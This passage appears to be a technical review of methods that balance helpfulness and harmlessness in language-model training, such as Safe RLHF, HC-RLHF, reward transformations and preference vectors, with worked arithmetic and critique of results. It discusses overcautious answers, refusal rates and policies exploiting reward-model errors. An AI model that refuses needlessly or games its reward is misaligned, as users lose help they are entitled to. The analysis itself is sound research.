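A limit on the average cost lets very safe answers offset very harmful ones. Nine answers with a cost of −5 and one with a cost of +20 average −2.5, which meets a limit of 0. A stricter limit of −3 has the same problem, because nine answers at −6 and one at +20 average −3.4. But a policy with nine answers at −0.5 and one at +5 averages +0.05 and fails the limit of 0, although its one harmful answer has a much lower cost.

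The policy can also lower its average cost without making any harmful answer safer. If extra warnings lower the cost of each of the nine safe answers from −5 to −8, the average falls from −2.5 to −5.2. Costs have no minimum, so the policy can keep lowering the average this way, which pushes it towards overcautious answers. Beaver-v3's low rate of harmful answers suggests that the problem stayed limited in this case, but the constraint did not guarantee that.

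#### Confidence in the average

Safe RLHF also has to estimate the average cost from a sample of answers, so a policy can appear to meet the limit by luck. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, propose a method called HC-RLHF to prevent this. It sets some prompts aside and trains on the rest under a deliberately pessimistic constraint,

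average cost + K × (standard deviation of costs) ≤ limit,

where K depends on the required confidence and the number of samples. The finished policy then answers the prompts that training never used. The method calculates an upper bound on the true average cost, and if that bound is above the limit it returns no model at all.

For m answers and 90% confidence, the upper bound is the sample average plus t × (standard deviation)/√m, where t comes from Student's t-test. The ten answers with an average of −2.5 have a standard deviation of 7.9, so their upper bound is +0.96 and the policy fails. With 1,000 answers in the same proportions, the bound is −2.2 and the policy passes, although one answer in ten is still very harmful, because the final test only accounts for uncertainty about the average. The pessimistic constraint discourages widely spread costs during training, but it penalises unusually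 safe answers along with unusually harmful ones.

The proof assumes that the estimates follow a normal distribution. This is approximately true for the average of a large sample, but rare, extreme costs make the approximation poor for smaller samples. If 99% of answers have a cost of −0.1 and 1% have a cost of +20, the true average is +0.1 and the policy should fail. A test of 100 answers has a 37% chance of including no harmful answer, in which case the policy passes, even though the method is supposed to guarantee at most a 10% chance of such an error. Chittepu and colleagues point out that the bound can instead be calculated with Hoeffding's inequality, which doesn't assume a normal distribution. But Hoeffding's inequality requires costs with a known minimum and maximum, and the outputs of a standard cost model have neither.

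A more basic problem is that HC-RLHF trains its cost model on comparisons alone, without the safety labels, which makes the zero point arbitrary again. In the Peking team's test, a model trained this way matched barely more than half of the safety labels. HC-RLHF's guarantee is that the average cost is below 0, but 0 no longer separates safe answers from unsafe ones.

The experiments used three small models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. On 100 unseen prompts, GPT-4 compared the answers of two versions of LLaMA3.2-3B:

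| Judged on | HC-RLHF better | Tie | Safe RLHF better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 55% | 15% | 30% |
| Harmlessness | 46% | 25% | 29% |

These results favour HC-RLHF, though 46 wins against 29 is not far beyond what chance could produce. To check the guarantee, Chittepu and colleagues repeated the procedure 30 times with the smallest model and never obtained a policy above the limit. If the true failure rate were 10%, this would happen about 4% of the time, so the result supports the promised rate. However, all 30 policies passed the final test, so the experiment doesn't show that the test would reject a policy above the limit. In one run at each of five limits, both methods met 0, −4 and −7, but only HC-RLHF met −9 and −12.

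#### A fixed penalty and a cost between 0 and 1

In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) change both the cost model and how the limit works. They argue that comparisons can overwhelm the safety labels in Safe RLHF's cost model. When two answers are both safe, the comparison still pushes up the cost of the slightly worse one. Five answers to a prompt form ten pairs but have only five labels, and the imbalance grows with the number of answers. A safe answer could therefore end up with a positive cost.

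This count doesn't match the Peking team's published loss. That loss includes the labels of both answers in every pair, so ten pairs contribute ten comparison terms and twenty label terms. If the cost of the least safe of several safe answers rises to 0, the label term in each of its pairs with a safer answer pushes that cost down more strongly than the comparison term pushes it up. The best-fitting cost of a safe answer therefore stays below 0, as long as the harm rankings agree with the labels. A neural network can still give individual answers a cost with the wrong sign, but the number of pairs doesn't make such errors unavoidable.

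The second complaint is that Safe RLHF's cost model reacts to alarming words. When asked how a character in a novel could pick a lock, one model answered that this isn't realistic without a lockpick and suggested a locksmith. The cost model scored this answer as unsafe.

Pandit and colleagues therefore trained a classifier on 2,500 prompts and answers that people had labelled safe or unsafe. Its output passes through a sigmoid, so the cost lies between 0 and 1. This limits how much safe answers can offset harmful ones. Nine answers at 0.02 and one at 0.98 average about 0.12. The average is therefore close to the share of harmful answers, and extra warnings can hardly lower it. The drawback is that all clearly harmful answers get almost the same cost, whether they contain an insult or instructions for a poison.

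Of 1,000 answers from a Safe RLHF policy, the new cost model classified 786 as safe, and an expert agreed on 714 of them (90.8%). Safe RLHF's cost model classified only 94 as safe, and the expert agreed on 86 (91.5%). The older model therefore seems to have classified hundreds of safe answers as unsafe. This is hard to reconcile with the Peking team's results, in which a cost model trained on all three rounds matched 85.83% of the safety labels. Some of the difference may come from the prompts or the set-up rather than the design. Dai and colleagues had also tried using a safety classifier's raw output as the cost, and found it much less effective at improving harmlessness than their own cost model.

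In place of an adjustable multiplier, Pandit and colleagues use a fixed penalty λ that applies only above the limit:

average R − λ × max(average C − limit, 0).

They state that if rewards lie between −R_max and R_max, and the penalty λ is at least R_max/ε, the best policy exceeds the limit by no more than ε and is at least as helpful as the best policy within the limit. The argument seems to need twice that penalty if rewards can be as low as −R_max. With R_max = 20 and ε = 0.01, λ would have to be at least 2,000. If rewards have no maximum, no finite penalty is certain to be enough. They chose a moderate λ by experiment, without using R_max, so the theorem's guarantee does not cover the policies they trained.

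The penalty still depends on the average. Pandit and colleagues acknowledge this and say that enforcing the limit on every answer would require a brittle worst-case constraint. An intermediate option would be to calculate max(C − limit, 0) for each answer and penalise the average of those values. Answers within the limit would then add nothing to the penalty, so they could not offset harmful ones.

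People compared the new policy with Safe RLHF on 1,172 prompts, some of them jailbreaks, which disguise a harmful request as an innocent one. Counting ties as half, they preferred the new policy 59% of the time for harmlessness and 54% for helpfulness. (The abstract gives about 60% for both, but its helpfulness figure comes from a comparison with another method.) On 120 new jailbreak prompts, the new policy gave 106 safe answers and Safe RLHF gave 22. That gap is much larger than one would expect from the human comparison, and the cost model used to train the new policy also judged these answers.

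#### Training directly on the labels

Safe RLHF needs a reward model and a cost model as well as the policy, while SafeDPO (Kim et al., 2025) trains only the policy. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (Du, Kong and Srikant, 2025) describes SafeDPO as swapping the winner and loser in a helpfulness comparison whenever the winner is unsafe and the loser is safe, then running DPO on the result. The swaps depend only on the safety labels, so the unit of a cost score doesn't matter, but a severe harm has the same effect on the order as a mild one.

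Du and colleagues keep the multiplier and train two models. The first is an ordinary DPO model for helpfulness. How much it raises or lowers an answer's probability, compared with the starting model, shows the answer's reward. The second is the policy itself, which learns from the harm comparisons. The best policy for a given λ satisfies

R − λC = β log(π/π₀) + a constant for the prompt,

and solving this for C gives

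C = (R − β log(π/π₀) − constant) / λ.

Putting this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula for harm cancels the constant, so the policy can learn directly from workers' choices about which answer was more harmful.

Updating λ requires an average cost with a meaningful zero, which cannot be determined from comparisons. Du and colleagues propose asking several people whether each answer is safe and using the log-odds of the share who say it isn't as the cost. If half call an answer unsafe, its cost is 0. But if ten people all call it safe, the estimated cost is minus infinity, so the procedure needs bounded costs in practice as well as in the proof.

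The proof assumes that true rewards and costs never exceed known limits, R_max and C_max, in either direction. Its error bound contains the factor

e^(C_max) + e^(−C_max) + 2,

which is about 150 for costs within ±5 and about 485 million for costs within ±20. The guarantee is therefore of little use for a cost model with a wide range of scores, even if a maximum exists.

Du and colleagues did not collect human safety labels during training. They either fixed λ at a value from 1 to 4 or updated it using a released Beaver cost model. Starting from Alpaca-7B, their method did better than SafeDPO, but Beaver-v3 had the best results on the Safe RLHF test prompts. The reward and cost models from the first Beaver round scored the responses to these prompts, and this may have favoured Beaver-v3. Du and colleagues report that their method scored better than all the others on TruthfulQA, a set of questions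 that invite common misconceptions.

#### The whole distribution, and adjustment after training

Another way to stop safe answers from offsetting harmful ones is to constrain more than the average cost. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) describes RAD (2026) as requiring the policy's whole distribution of costs to compare favourably with a reference distribution. In the simplest version of such a rule, the share of answers above any given cost must be no larger than in the reference. A policy with one answer in ten at +20 would then fail against a reference whose worst answers cost +5, however safe the other nine were. Stretching the cost scale in the same way for both distributions would not change the result.

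The same paper introduces LARA, which changes how answers are selected without changing the language model. The model writes several answers to each of a small set of prompts, and the reward and cost models score them. From these scores, LARA estimates the average cost that an ideally trained policy would have at any given λ. This average never rises as λ increases, because its rate of change is −1/β times the variance of the costs, and a variance cannot be negative. A simple search can therefore find the λ at which the average cost equals the limit. When a user sends a prompt, the model writes N answers and LARA returns the one with the highest R − λC.

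A developer who wants a stricter limit only has to repeat the search. The derivation assumes that rewards and costs are bounded, and the limit still applies to the average cost, as in Safe RLHF. Choosing the best of N answers also doesn't exactly reproduce the ideal policy. In the earlier two-answer example, the search finds λ = 1, where both answers have the same combined score. At λ = 0.9, the ideal policy would give the full answer 55% of the time, for an average cost of 0.1. Choosing the best of 16 would give it almost every time, because at least one of the 16 is nearly certain to be a full answer, and the average cost would be close to +1. With many different prompts, the switch from one answer to another happens at different values of λ, so these errors partly even out. Chittepu and colleagues report that LARA improved the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness, and that choosing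 the best of N worked better than adjusting the model's output word by word. They warn that λ may be wrong if users' prompts differ from those in the search.

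## Scoring against a reference answer before adding two rewards

Safe RLHF sets a fixed zero point for harm scores by asking people which answers are safe. A developer without such labels can instead choose a reference answer for each prompt and measure other answers' scores relative to its score. To compute the training reward, Wang and colleagues subtract the reference answer's score, pass the difference through a function that flattens out once an answer is good enough, and then add the rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness.

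### Turning the chance of beating a reference into a reward

The derivation starts from what the trained policy should produce, which is the answers the starting model would write, restricted to the good ones. By Bayes' rule, the probability of answer y under that restriction is proportional to

π₀(y | x) × P(good | x, y).

If the starting model assigns equal probability to two answers and the first is twice as likely to be good as the second, the trained policy should give the first twice as often. Raising P(good | x, y) to the power 1/β strengthens this preference when β is below 1 and weakens it when β is above 1.

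With a training reward u and a KL coefficient β, the best policy under the usual RLHF objective is proportional to π₀(y | x) × exp(u(x, y)/β). The two expressions agree when

u(x, y) = log P(good | x, y).

Wang and colleagues count an answer as good if a rater would prefer it to the reference answer. Under the Bradley-Terry model this has probability σ(r − r_ref), which gives the log-sigmoid-centred transformation:

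u(x, y) = log σ(r(x, y) − r_ref(x)).

Subtracting the reference answer's score cancels each prompt's arbitrary constant, which would otherwise matter because the log-sigmoid is curved. Without the subtraction, adding 5 to every score on a prompt would make mediocre answers look good enough and leave little reward for improving them. In a test on helpfulness, the log-sigmoid with a fixed reference of 0 did worse than the raw reward. Subtracting the reference without the log-sigmoid changed nothing, as expected from the KL objective.

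The transformed reward can't rise above 0. It is −0.69 for an answer that scores the same as the reference, −0.05 for one that scores 3 points higher and −3.05 for one that scores 3 points lower. Improving a poor answer therefore raises the transformed reward almost as much as the raw reward, while improving a very good answer raises it by almost nothing.

Wang and colleagues illustrate this with two answers that beat the reference 99% and 99.9% of the time. Their raw scores differ by

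ln(0.999/0.001) − ln(0.99/0.01) = 6.91 − 4.60 = 2.31,

so at β = 1 training multiplies the relative probability of the better answer by e^2.31, or about 10. Under the transformed reward the gap is ln(0.999) − ln(0.99), or 0.009, and the factor is 1.01. If the reference is already good, a reader would hardly notice the difference between the two answers, and a learned reward model probably can't detect it reliably.

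Both factors grow as the KL penalty shrinks. The weakest penalties in the team's helpfulness experiments correspond to β of about 0.09 for the raw reward and 0.02 for the transformed one. In theory, the best policy at those settings favours the 99.9% answer by a factor of more than 200 billion under the raw reward and about 1.6 under the transformed one. No real training run gets that far, but the raw reward still strongly favours tiny improvements to answers that are already very good.

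### Addition as logical AND

Adding two transformed rewards adds two logarithms, which is the same as multiplying the probabilities inside them:

log P(good on helpfulness) + log P(good on harmlessness) = log [P(good on helpfulness) × P(good on harmlessness)].

If the two judgements are independent, the product is the probability that the answer is good on both aims, a logical AND. A raw sum has no such meaning, as the paper's second example shows:

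| Chance of beating the reference on each aim | Sum of raw leads over the references | Chance of beating both |
|---|---|---|
| 90% and 90% | 2.20 + 2.20 = 4.39 | 81% |
| 45% and 99% | −0.20 + 4.60 = 4.39 | 44.6% |

The raw sums are equal, so training on them doesn't favor the balanced answer. Training on the transformed rewards with β = 1 multiplies the balanced answer's relative probability by 81/44.6, or about 1.8.

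The transformation removes each reward's arbitrary zero point but not its arbitrary unit. In the toxic gas example, a full answer leads a refusal by 2 points on helpfulness and trails it by 1 on harmlessness. If the full answer matches the helpfulness reference and the refusal matches the harmlessness reference, the full answer has a 50% × 27% = 13% chance of being good on both aims and the refusal has a 12% × 50% = 6% chance, so training favours the full answer by a factor of 2.3. If the harmlessness model trains for longer and its gaps triple, the full answer's chance falls to 2.4%, and training favours the refusal by a factor of 2.5.

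#### Are the two judgements independent?

Separate reward models don't measure how often the same rater would judge an answer both helpful and harmless, so Wang and colleagues have to assume that, for a given prompt and answer, the verdict on helpfulness is independent of the verdict on harmlessness. Under this assumption, helpful answers can still be more harmful than unhelpful ones on the whole.

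The assumption can fail when raters disagree about an answer. Suppose half of them consider some advice on drug doses both helpful and harmless, and the other half consider it neither. Each reward model estimates 50% and the product is 25%, but the true share of raters who consider it both is 50%. If instead the raters who find the advice helpful are exactly those who find it dangerous, the true share is zero.

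For chances p and q, the true share must lie between p + q − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and the smaller of p and q. This gives 80–90% for the balanced answer in the paper's example and 44–45% for the lopsided one, so the balanced answer scores higher whether or not the judgements are independent. Independence matters more for contested answers. An answer with chances of 50% and 50% has a product of 25%, but its true share could be from 0 to 50%. One with chances of 30% and 90% has a product of 27%, but its true share could be from 20 to 30%, so the answer with the higher product could have the lower true share. Anthropic's comparisons can't show where the true shares fall within these ranges, because the helpfulness and harmlessness labels come from different prompts. A proper test would need several people to judge the same answers on both aims.

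### The experiments with PaLM 2

The policy was PaLM-2-XXS, a small Google language model that the team first fine-tuned on the preferred answers in Anthropic's helpfulness data. Two T5-base models, each with 220 million parameters, supplied the rewards, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. The team trained the reward models on half of the comparisons and took prompts for RLHF from the other half. It repeated the RLHF training at several penalty strengths to compare policies at similar KL divergence from the starting model.

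#### One aim at a time

For harmlessness, the reference was a canned refusal, some variation of "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, it was the 85th percentile of the starting model's own scores on the same prompt. To estimate that percentile, the team sampled 64 answers per prompt and trained two more models to predict the mean and standard deviation of the answers' scores, assuming the scores were normally distributed.

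Two models judged the results. T5-XXL, a larger preference model, counted a helpfulness win when an answer beat the 85th percentile of the starting model's answers, and a harmlessness win when it beat the 95th. A medium-sized PaLM 2 model compared each answer with a random one from the starting model. Under both judges, policies trained on the transformed reward had higher win rates for helpfulness and harmlessness at every level of divergence. Wang and colleagues show the win rates only as plots, so the size of the advantage is hard to quote. The agreement between the judges is useful because T5-XXL was trained on the same comparisons as the reward models and could make the same mistakes, while PaLM 2 judged from a written instruction.

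Policies trained on the transformed reward also had more tightly grouped scores, with fewer very low and very high ones. Policies trained on the raw reward often wrote helpful answers as lists, and often responded to sensitive prompts by telling users to see a therapist, doctor or lawyer, much like Anthropic's early policies in 2022. The reward models scored both behaviours too highly, and both were substantially rarer after training on the transformed reward.

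#### Both aims together

To train for both aims, the team added the two transformed rewards without weights. The comparison policy used

w × helpfulness + (1 − w) × harmlessness

with raw scores. The team tried values of w from 0.1 to 0.9 and reported the best. An answer won if T5-XXL scored it above the starting model's median on both helpfulness and harmlessness.

The transformed sum did better than the raw sum in RLHF and in best-of-N sampling from the starting model, with N up to 191. Best-of-N is the cleaner test of the AND argument because the transformation never changes which answer scores highest under a single reward, so any gain with two rewards must come from how they combine. In RLHF, the gap was largest far from the starting model, where over-optimisation reduced the raw sum's win rate. Training on the raw sum had pushed harmlessness scores very high, even though harmlessness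 had the smaller weight, and the policy then exploited the helpfulness model's errors more heavily to keep helpfulness scores up too.

However, the measure of success favours the transformed sum. It counts answers that pass a threshold on both aims, which is almost exactly what the transformed reward is designed to produce. A weighted sum is designed for a different goal, and the experiment doesn't show how it would perform on another measure, such as the average of the two win rates.

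A more serious limit is that the RLHF prompts for these runs came only from the helpfulness data. Wang and colleagues chose this because Anthropic had reported a tension between the two aims. Harmlessness is easier to reconcile with helpfulness on ordinary questions than on requests for a weapon, so the results are weak evidence about the requests where the two aims conflict most.

### Choosing what counts as good enough

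With no explicit weight, the choice of references sets the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness. If the harmlessness reference is low, most answers score well above it, the harmlessness reward flattens out, and training concentrates on helpfulness. Wang and colleagues chose their references based on the best weight for the raw rewards. In best-of-N that weight was w = 0.5, so they used the starting model's median for both aims. In RLHF it was 0.6, so they raised the helpfulness reference to the 75th percentile. They say these choices are probably not the best ones. A percentile is still easier to interpret than a weight on two scores with different units.

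The experiments used the canned refusal as a reference only in the harmlessness runs, so they never tested it where refusing would reduce helpfulness. Its clear advantage over a percentile is that it means roughly the same thing on every prompt. If the starting model gives mostly harmful answers to a request, its median answer is harmful too, and a policy can beat that median without being safe.

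But a refusal is a low standard for quality. An answer 3 points worse than the refusal loses 2.36 points of transformed reward, while no answer can gain more than 0.69 over it. Training therefore mainly removes answers that are worse than a refusal, and does much less to turn a stock refusal into one that explains the danger or offers safe help. So a refusal is a reasonable reference for preventing harm, but a poor one for Anthropic's later goal of an assistant that is harmless without being evasive.

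### Other curves

Fu and colleagues tested the log-sigmoid transformation independently, with a single reward for general quality and Gemma2-2B, a small Google model. After one pass through the training prompts, they compared each policy with the starting model, correcting for answer length. The policy trained on raw scores had collapsed and won 0.1% of the time. The log-sigmoid policy won 47.6% of the time, and the policy trained with their own method, a plain sigmoid of the centred score, won 70.8%. The log-sigmoid prevented a collapse but, on this measure, left the model slightly worse than before training, although its MT-Bench score rose slightly, from 4.56 to 4.82. Fu and colleagues appear to have used one KL coefficient for all methods, whereas Wang and colleagues compared policies at similar divergence, so a stronger penalty might have helped the log-sigmoid.

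The log-sigmoid limits the reward only from above, so a very poor answer can still earn a huge negative reward. Both studies train with PPO, an algorithm that uses a second network, the critic, to predict rewards. Fu and colleagues argue that extreme rewards destabilise the critic. Their results with GRPO, an algorithm without a critic, support this explanation. The sigmoid helped less there, and with Qwen3-4B, an Alibaba model, the raw reward did slightly better (84% against 81%). They also found that one reference answer per prompt worked about as well as ten, so centring adds little computation.

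A third curve comes from economics. Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, borrow the Inada conditions, which describe how much a person gains from one more unit of a good. A starving person gains enormously from a loaf of bread, and someone with a full larder gains almost nothing. With the settings they selected, the harmlessness reward becomes

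2r if r is 0 or less, and ln(r + 1) if r is above 0,

and the helpfulness reward stays as it was. The three curves treat the same lead or deficit very differently:

| Score minus reference or threshold | Log-sigmoid | Sigmoid | Utility-inspired |
|---|---|---|---|
| −8 | −8.00 | 0.0003 | −16 |
| −4 | −4.02 | 0.02 | −8 |
| 0 | −0.69 | 0.50 | 0 |
| +4 | −0.02 | 0.98 | 1.61 |
| +8 | −0.0003 | 0.9997 | 2.20 |

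Moving an answer from −8 to −4 raises its reward by 4 under the log-sigmoid, 8 under the utility-inspired curve and only 0.02 under the sigmoid. This is a drawback of the sigmoid for harmlessness, since a policy gains almost nothing from making a terrible answer less bad. Adding two sigmoids also doesn't work as a logical AND, because the sum can favor an answer that is less likely to be good on both measures. An answer with a 99% chance of being good on one and a 30% chance on the other scores 1.29, while an answer with a 60% chance on each scores 1.20, even though the first has a 30% chance of being good on both and the second has 36%.

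#### A gain that a constant reproduces

Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on Anthropic's data and had a language model compare its answers with those of a policy trained on the plain sum. Excluding ties, the new policy won 75% of the harmlessness comparisons and 52% of the helpfulness comparisons. Ties made up 55% of the harmlessness comparisons, and counting each tie as half a win lowers the harmlessness figure to 61%.

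The threshold is 0 on every prompt, even though the zero point of the scores is arbitrary. Maura-Rivero and colleagues consider a fixed threshold more principled than a reference that depends on the prompt. But the uncentred log-sigmoid failed in Wang and colleagues' test, which suggests that the reference should depend on the prompt.

The appendix also contains an accidental check on the main result. Some of the settings in the search make the curve a straight line with a slope of 1, which only adds a constant to the reward and leaves the best policy unchanged. One of these runs added 3 points to every helpfulness score. It won 75% of the harmlessness comparisons and 52% of the helpfulness comparisons, the same as the selected curve. The shape of the curve can't have caused this run's results, but chance variation between training runs or the effect of the constant on the learning algorithm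 could have. The reported standard errors of about 1 percentage point don't cover variation between training runs.

Other results in the search are just as erratic. With a straight line above the threshold, increasing the slope for harmful answers from 2 to 3 should make the policy more careful, but its harmlessness figure (ties counted as half) fell from 57% to 33%. The baseline was also weak. In the published samples, it answered a question about surge protectors by saying that it didn't understand and that it was not a doctor. Steep penalties on bad answers may well be a good idea, but these experiments provide little evidence for them.

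### Weighting safety rules by their entropy

Harmlessness can itself be a sum of many scores. *ENCORE* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) splits it into ten rules, such as respecting privacy and not encouraging violence. Llama3-70B-Instruct rated about 70,000 pairs of answers on each rule from 0 to 1, and a smaller model learned to predict the ratings. Because the scale is fixed at both ends, the ratings avoid the arbitrary zero of a preference model's scores, but someone still has to decide how much each rule counts.

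ENCORE sets the weights from the entropy of each rule's ratings,

H = −Σ p × log p,

where p is the share of answers that received a given rating. Entropy is zero if every answer gets the same rating and highest if the ratings are spread evenly. Each rule's weight is proportional to e^(−H/2), so a rule with an entropy of 1 counts about 1.6 times as much as one with an entropy of 2. The reason for this choice is an observed correlation. Across the ten rules, those with higher entropy agreed less often with human preferences, with a correlation of −0.84 on Anthropic's data and −0.96 on data from the Peking University team behind Safe RLHF.

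The theoretical argument is weaker than the correlation. Li and colleagues prove that a rule which doesn't rate the better answer higher on average will get almost no weight in Bradley-Terry training, and they treat high entropy as a sign of such a rule. But quantiles have high entropy because they are evenly spread by construction, and they can still rank answers correctly. A coin toss between 0 and 1 has low entropy and is useless as a rating. Weighting by entropy would also give the largest weight to a rule that rates every answer the same. In an earlier and longer version, *Multi-head Reward Aggregation Guided by Entropy* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), they reply that a capable rater would rarely give such uniform ratings. Entropy is probably a useful warning sign for this kind of rater and these rules, but it would need checking again for others.

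On the safety part of RewardBench, a set of answer pairs for testing reward models, the weighting raised accuracy modestly:

| Reward model (Llama 3.1-8B) | Prompts from the "Do Not Answer" set | Safe questions that deserve an answer | All safety pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Bradley-Terry score | 80.8% | 60.0% | 82.7% |
| Ten rules, equal weights | 79.4% | 70.4% | 85.5% |
| Ten rules, weights from a trained network | 77.2% | 73.6% | 86.0% |
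| Ten rules, ENCORE weights | 91.9% | 72.4% | 88.5% |

Most of the gain over equal weights comes from harmful prompts, where the model has to prefer a refusal. The gain is 2 points on safe questions, where it has to prefer a real answer. Li and colleagues report a second test with a different starting model. Its five subscores are identical to those of another experiment in the longer version, but the averages differ (83.1% and 87.3%), so at least one of those rows must contain an error.

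All ten rules concern harm, and none rewards answering the question, so ENCORE would still need a separate helpfulness reward and a way to combine it with the harm score. Li and colleagues tested only the reward models and didn't train a policy on them.

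## Changing the balance after training with preference vectors

Most of the methods described so far fix the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness before training, through a weight, a limit or a reference answer. A developer who then finds the assistant too cautious has to train it again. Developers can instead train a separate model for each aim and combine the models' parameters, the billions of numbers that determine what a language model writes. They can then change the balance by arithmetic on those parameters, without retraining.

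### Averaging two models

An early version of this idea for RLHF comes from Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*. They train one copy of a model on each reward, always from the same starting point, and average the copies:

θ = λ × θ₁ + (1 − λ) × θ₂.

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the parameters of the two copies, and λ is a number from 0 to 1 that the developer chooses after training. Averaging works because fine-tuning leaves both copies close to their shared starting point, but it fails for networks trained from scratch.

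To be worthwhile, the averaged model, or "soup", should score at least as well on each reward as randomly sending requests to the two copies in the same proportions. The soups met this standard in tests on summarising text with LLaMA-7B. Rame and colleagues also retrained the model for many different weightings of the two rewards. The resulting curve had nearly the same shape as the soups' curve, and was slightly better on one set of texts and slightly worse on another.

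Each copy trains on one reward, so the relative scale of the two rewards no longer sets the balance directly. A reward with larger score gaps still moves its own copy further from the starting model, unless the developer adjusts the KL penalty. None of these experiments measured harmlessness. The summarising rewards measured completeness and factual accuracy, and the general-assistant rewards all measured overall quality.

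### From averages to vectors

In *Adaptive Helpfulness–Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, Liang, Hsu and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to helpfulness and harmlessness, using the Peking University comparison data used for Safe RLHF.

1. They fine-tuned a pretrained model to follow instructions, which gave the base model.
2. They trained two copies of it with DPO, one on the helpfulness comparisons and one on the harmlessness comparisons.
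3. They swapped the winner and loser in every comparison and trained two more copies, one unhelpful and one harmful.
4. They subtracted the parameters of each bad copy from those of its good counterpart. The differences are the preference vectors:

φ_helpful = θ_helpful − θ_unhelpful

φ_harmless = θ_harmless − θ_harmful

The final model adds both vectors to the base model:

θ = θ_base + η₁ × φ_helpful + η₂ × φ_harmless.

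The subtraction cancels whatever the good and bad copies both learned, such as the style of the dataset. The cosine of the angle between the two copies' movements from the base model averaged between −0.47 and −0.71, depending on the model and the aim. If it had been −1, the copies would have moved in exactly opposite directions, and subtracting one from the other would only have made the step longer.

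In a soup, the coefficients add up to 1, so more of one aim means less of the other. The preference vector coefficients η₁ and η₂ don't have this constraint, and either can exceed 1 or be negative. A negative η₂ makes the model more harmful, so a developer who lets users set it has to restrict its range.

The helpfulness and harmlessness vectors also overlap, with a cosine similarity between 0.34 and 0.40, so adding one moves the model somewhat in the direction of the other. Liang and colleagues offer this as a reason they found little conflict between the two aims.

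### Scores from different judges

The team tested Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B with both coefficients set to 1. It compared the results with those of four other methods: Safe RLHF, a rewarded soup with λ = 0.5, BFPO (a variant of DPO that ranks answers on both aims at once), and DPO-safe-first. Under that last method, the preferred answer is the more helpful one if both are safe, and the less harmful one otherwise.

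The reward and cost scores in the table come from models that Dai and colleagues released with Safe RLHF. The cost's sign is reversed, so a higher number means a safer answer, and zero still separates safe from unsafe. GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 10.

| Model and method | Helpfulness (reward model) | Harmlessness (cost model) | Helpfulness (GPT-4) | Harmlessness (GPT-4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
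| **Llama-3.2-3B** | | | | |
| Rewarded soup | 0.46 | 4.76 | 6.17 | 8.52 |
| Safe RLHF | 0.94 | 5.04 | 6.19 | 8.13 |
| BFPO | 1.01 | −1.58 | 4.89 | 4.50 |
| DPO-safe-first | 0.89 | −0.17 | 5.61 | 5.90 |
| Preference vectors | 1.39 | 3.59 | 6.21 | 8.68 |
| **Llama-3.1-8B** | | | | |
| Rewarded soup | 1.81 | 5.57 | 6.53 | 8.33 |
| Safe RLHF | 1.58 | 5.44 | 6.46 | 8.38 |
| BFPO | 0.74 | −1.59 | 4.86 | 5.25 |
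| DPO-safe-first | 0.72 | −0.45 | 5.50 | 5.95 |
| Preference vectors | 2.00 | 3.25 | 6.53 | 7.92 |

The 3-billion-parameter base model scored 0.25 for helpfulness and −2.27 for harmlessness. The vectors therefore raised helpfulness by 1.14 points and harmlessness by 5.86. If every prompt had gained the same 1.14 points in helpfulness, raters should prefer the new answers about 76% of the time. The average harmlessness score also rose above zero, the boundary between unsafe and safe answers.

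Which methods are on the Pareto frontier depends on the judge. For the 3B model, Safe RLHF and preference vectors are both on the frontier according to the reward and cost models. With GPT-4 as the judge, only preference vectors are, because GPT-4 rated them highest on both helpfulness and harmlessness. For the 8B model, preference vectors and the soup are on the frontier according to the reward and cost models. With GPT-4 as the judge, the soup and Safe RLHF are on it, but preference vectors are not, because they tie with the soup on helpfulness and score worse on harmlessness.

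A third automatic judge, Google's Perspective API, scores text for toxic language. On both Llama models, the answers from Safe RLHF and the soup got the highest toxicity scores, although the cost model had rated them the safest. Perspective is probably the least informative of the three judges here, because polite instructions for a crime contain little toxic language, while a refusal may name and condemn the crime.

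#### People and refusals

Volunteers, all computer science or engineering students, ranked answers from four methods without knowing which method had produced which answer. The questions came in ten sets, each with five on helpfulness and five on harmlessness. Separately, GPT-4 rated refusal in answers to harmless factual questions from TruthfulQA, on a scale from 0 (no refusal) to 1 (complete refusal).

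| Method | Human win rate, helpfulness | Human win rate, harmlessness | Average refusal score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soup | 38.4% | 58.6% | 0.189 |
| Safe RLHF | 31.8% | 55.0% | 0.212 |
| BFPO | 52.3% | 34.1% | 0.065 |
| Preference vectors | 77.5% | 52.2% | 0.101 |

The win rates are against the other three methods, not the base model. The volunteers clearly found preference vectors the most helpful. On harmlessness they ranked the soup first and preference vectors third, the same order as the cost model gave on Llama-3.1-8B, but 50 questions are hardly enough to rank three methods within 7 points of each other. The volunteers ranked BFPO second for helpfulness, while GPT-4 ranked it last on both Llama models.

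A language model judge can miss excessive caution. In one example, a user asked how to make an ex-partner regret a break-up, and the answer called this unethical and illegal and warned of criminal charges. GPT-4o approved of the answer, but people did not.

The refusal scores suggest that some of the extra harmlessness of Safe RLHF and the soup was needless caution. But TruthfulQA is a mild test, because few of its questions sound dangerous. The grader also had to look for disclaimers, and a disclaimer can be the right response to a question built on a misconception. Without a score for the base model, it is unclear how much of the 0.101 came from the vectors.

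### Sweeping the coefficients

With preference vectors, a developer can compare many balances of helpfulness and harmlessness without training a separate model for each. The comparison shows how much helpfulness is lost for a further gain in harmlessness, and whether another balance would be better on both, which a single trained model cannot show. On Llama-3.1-8B, Liang and colleagues set each coefficient to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, which gave 25 models from four DPO runs. The reward and cost scores changed fairly smoothly across the grid. A finer grid, from 0.5 to 1.5, revealed mild trade-offs. When the team raised both coefficients together, performance peaked at around 1, so the default was close to the best setting.

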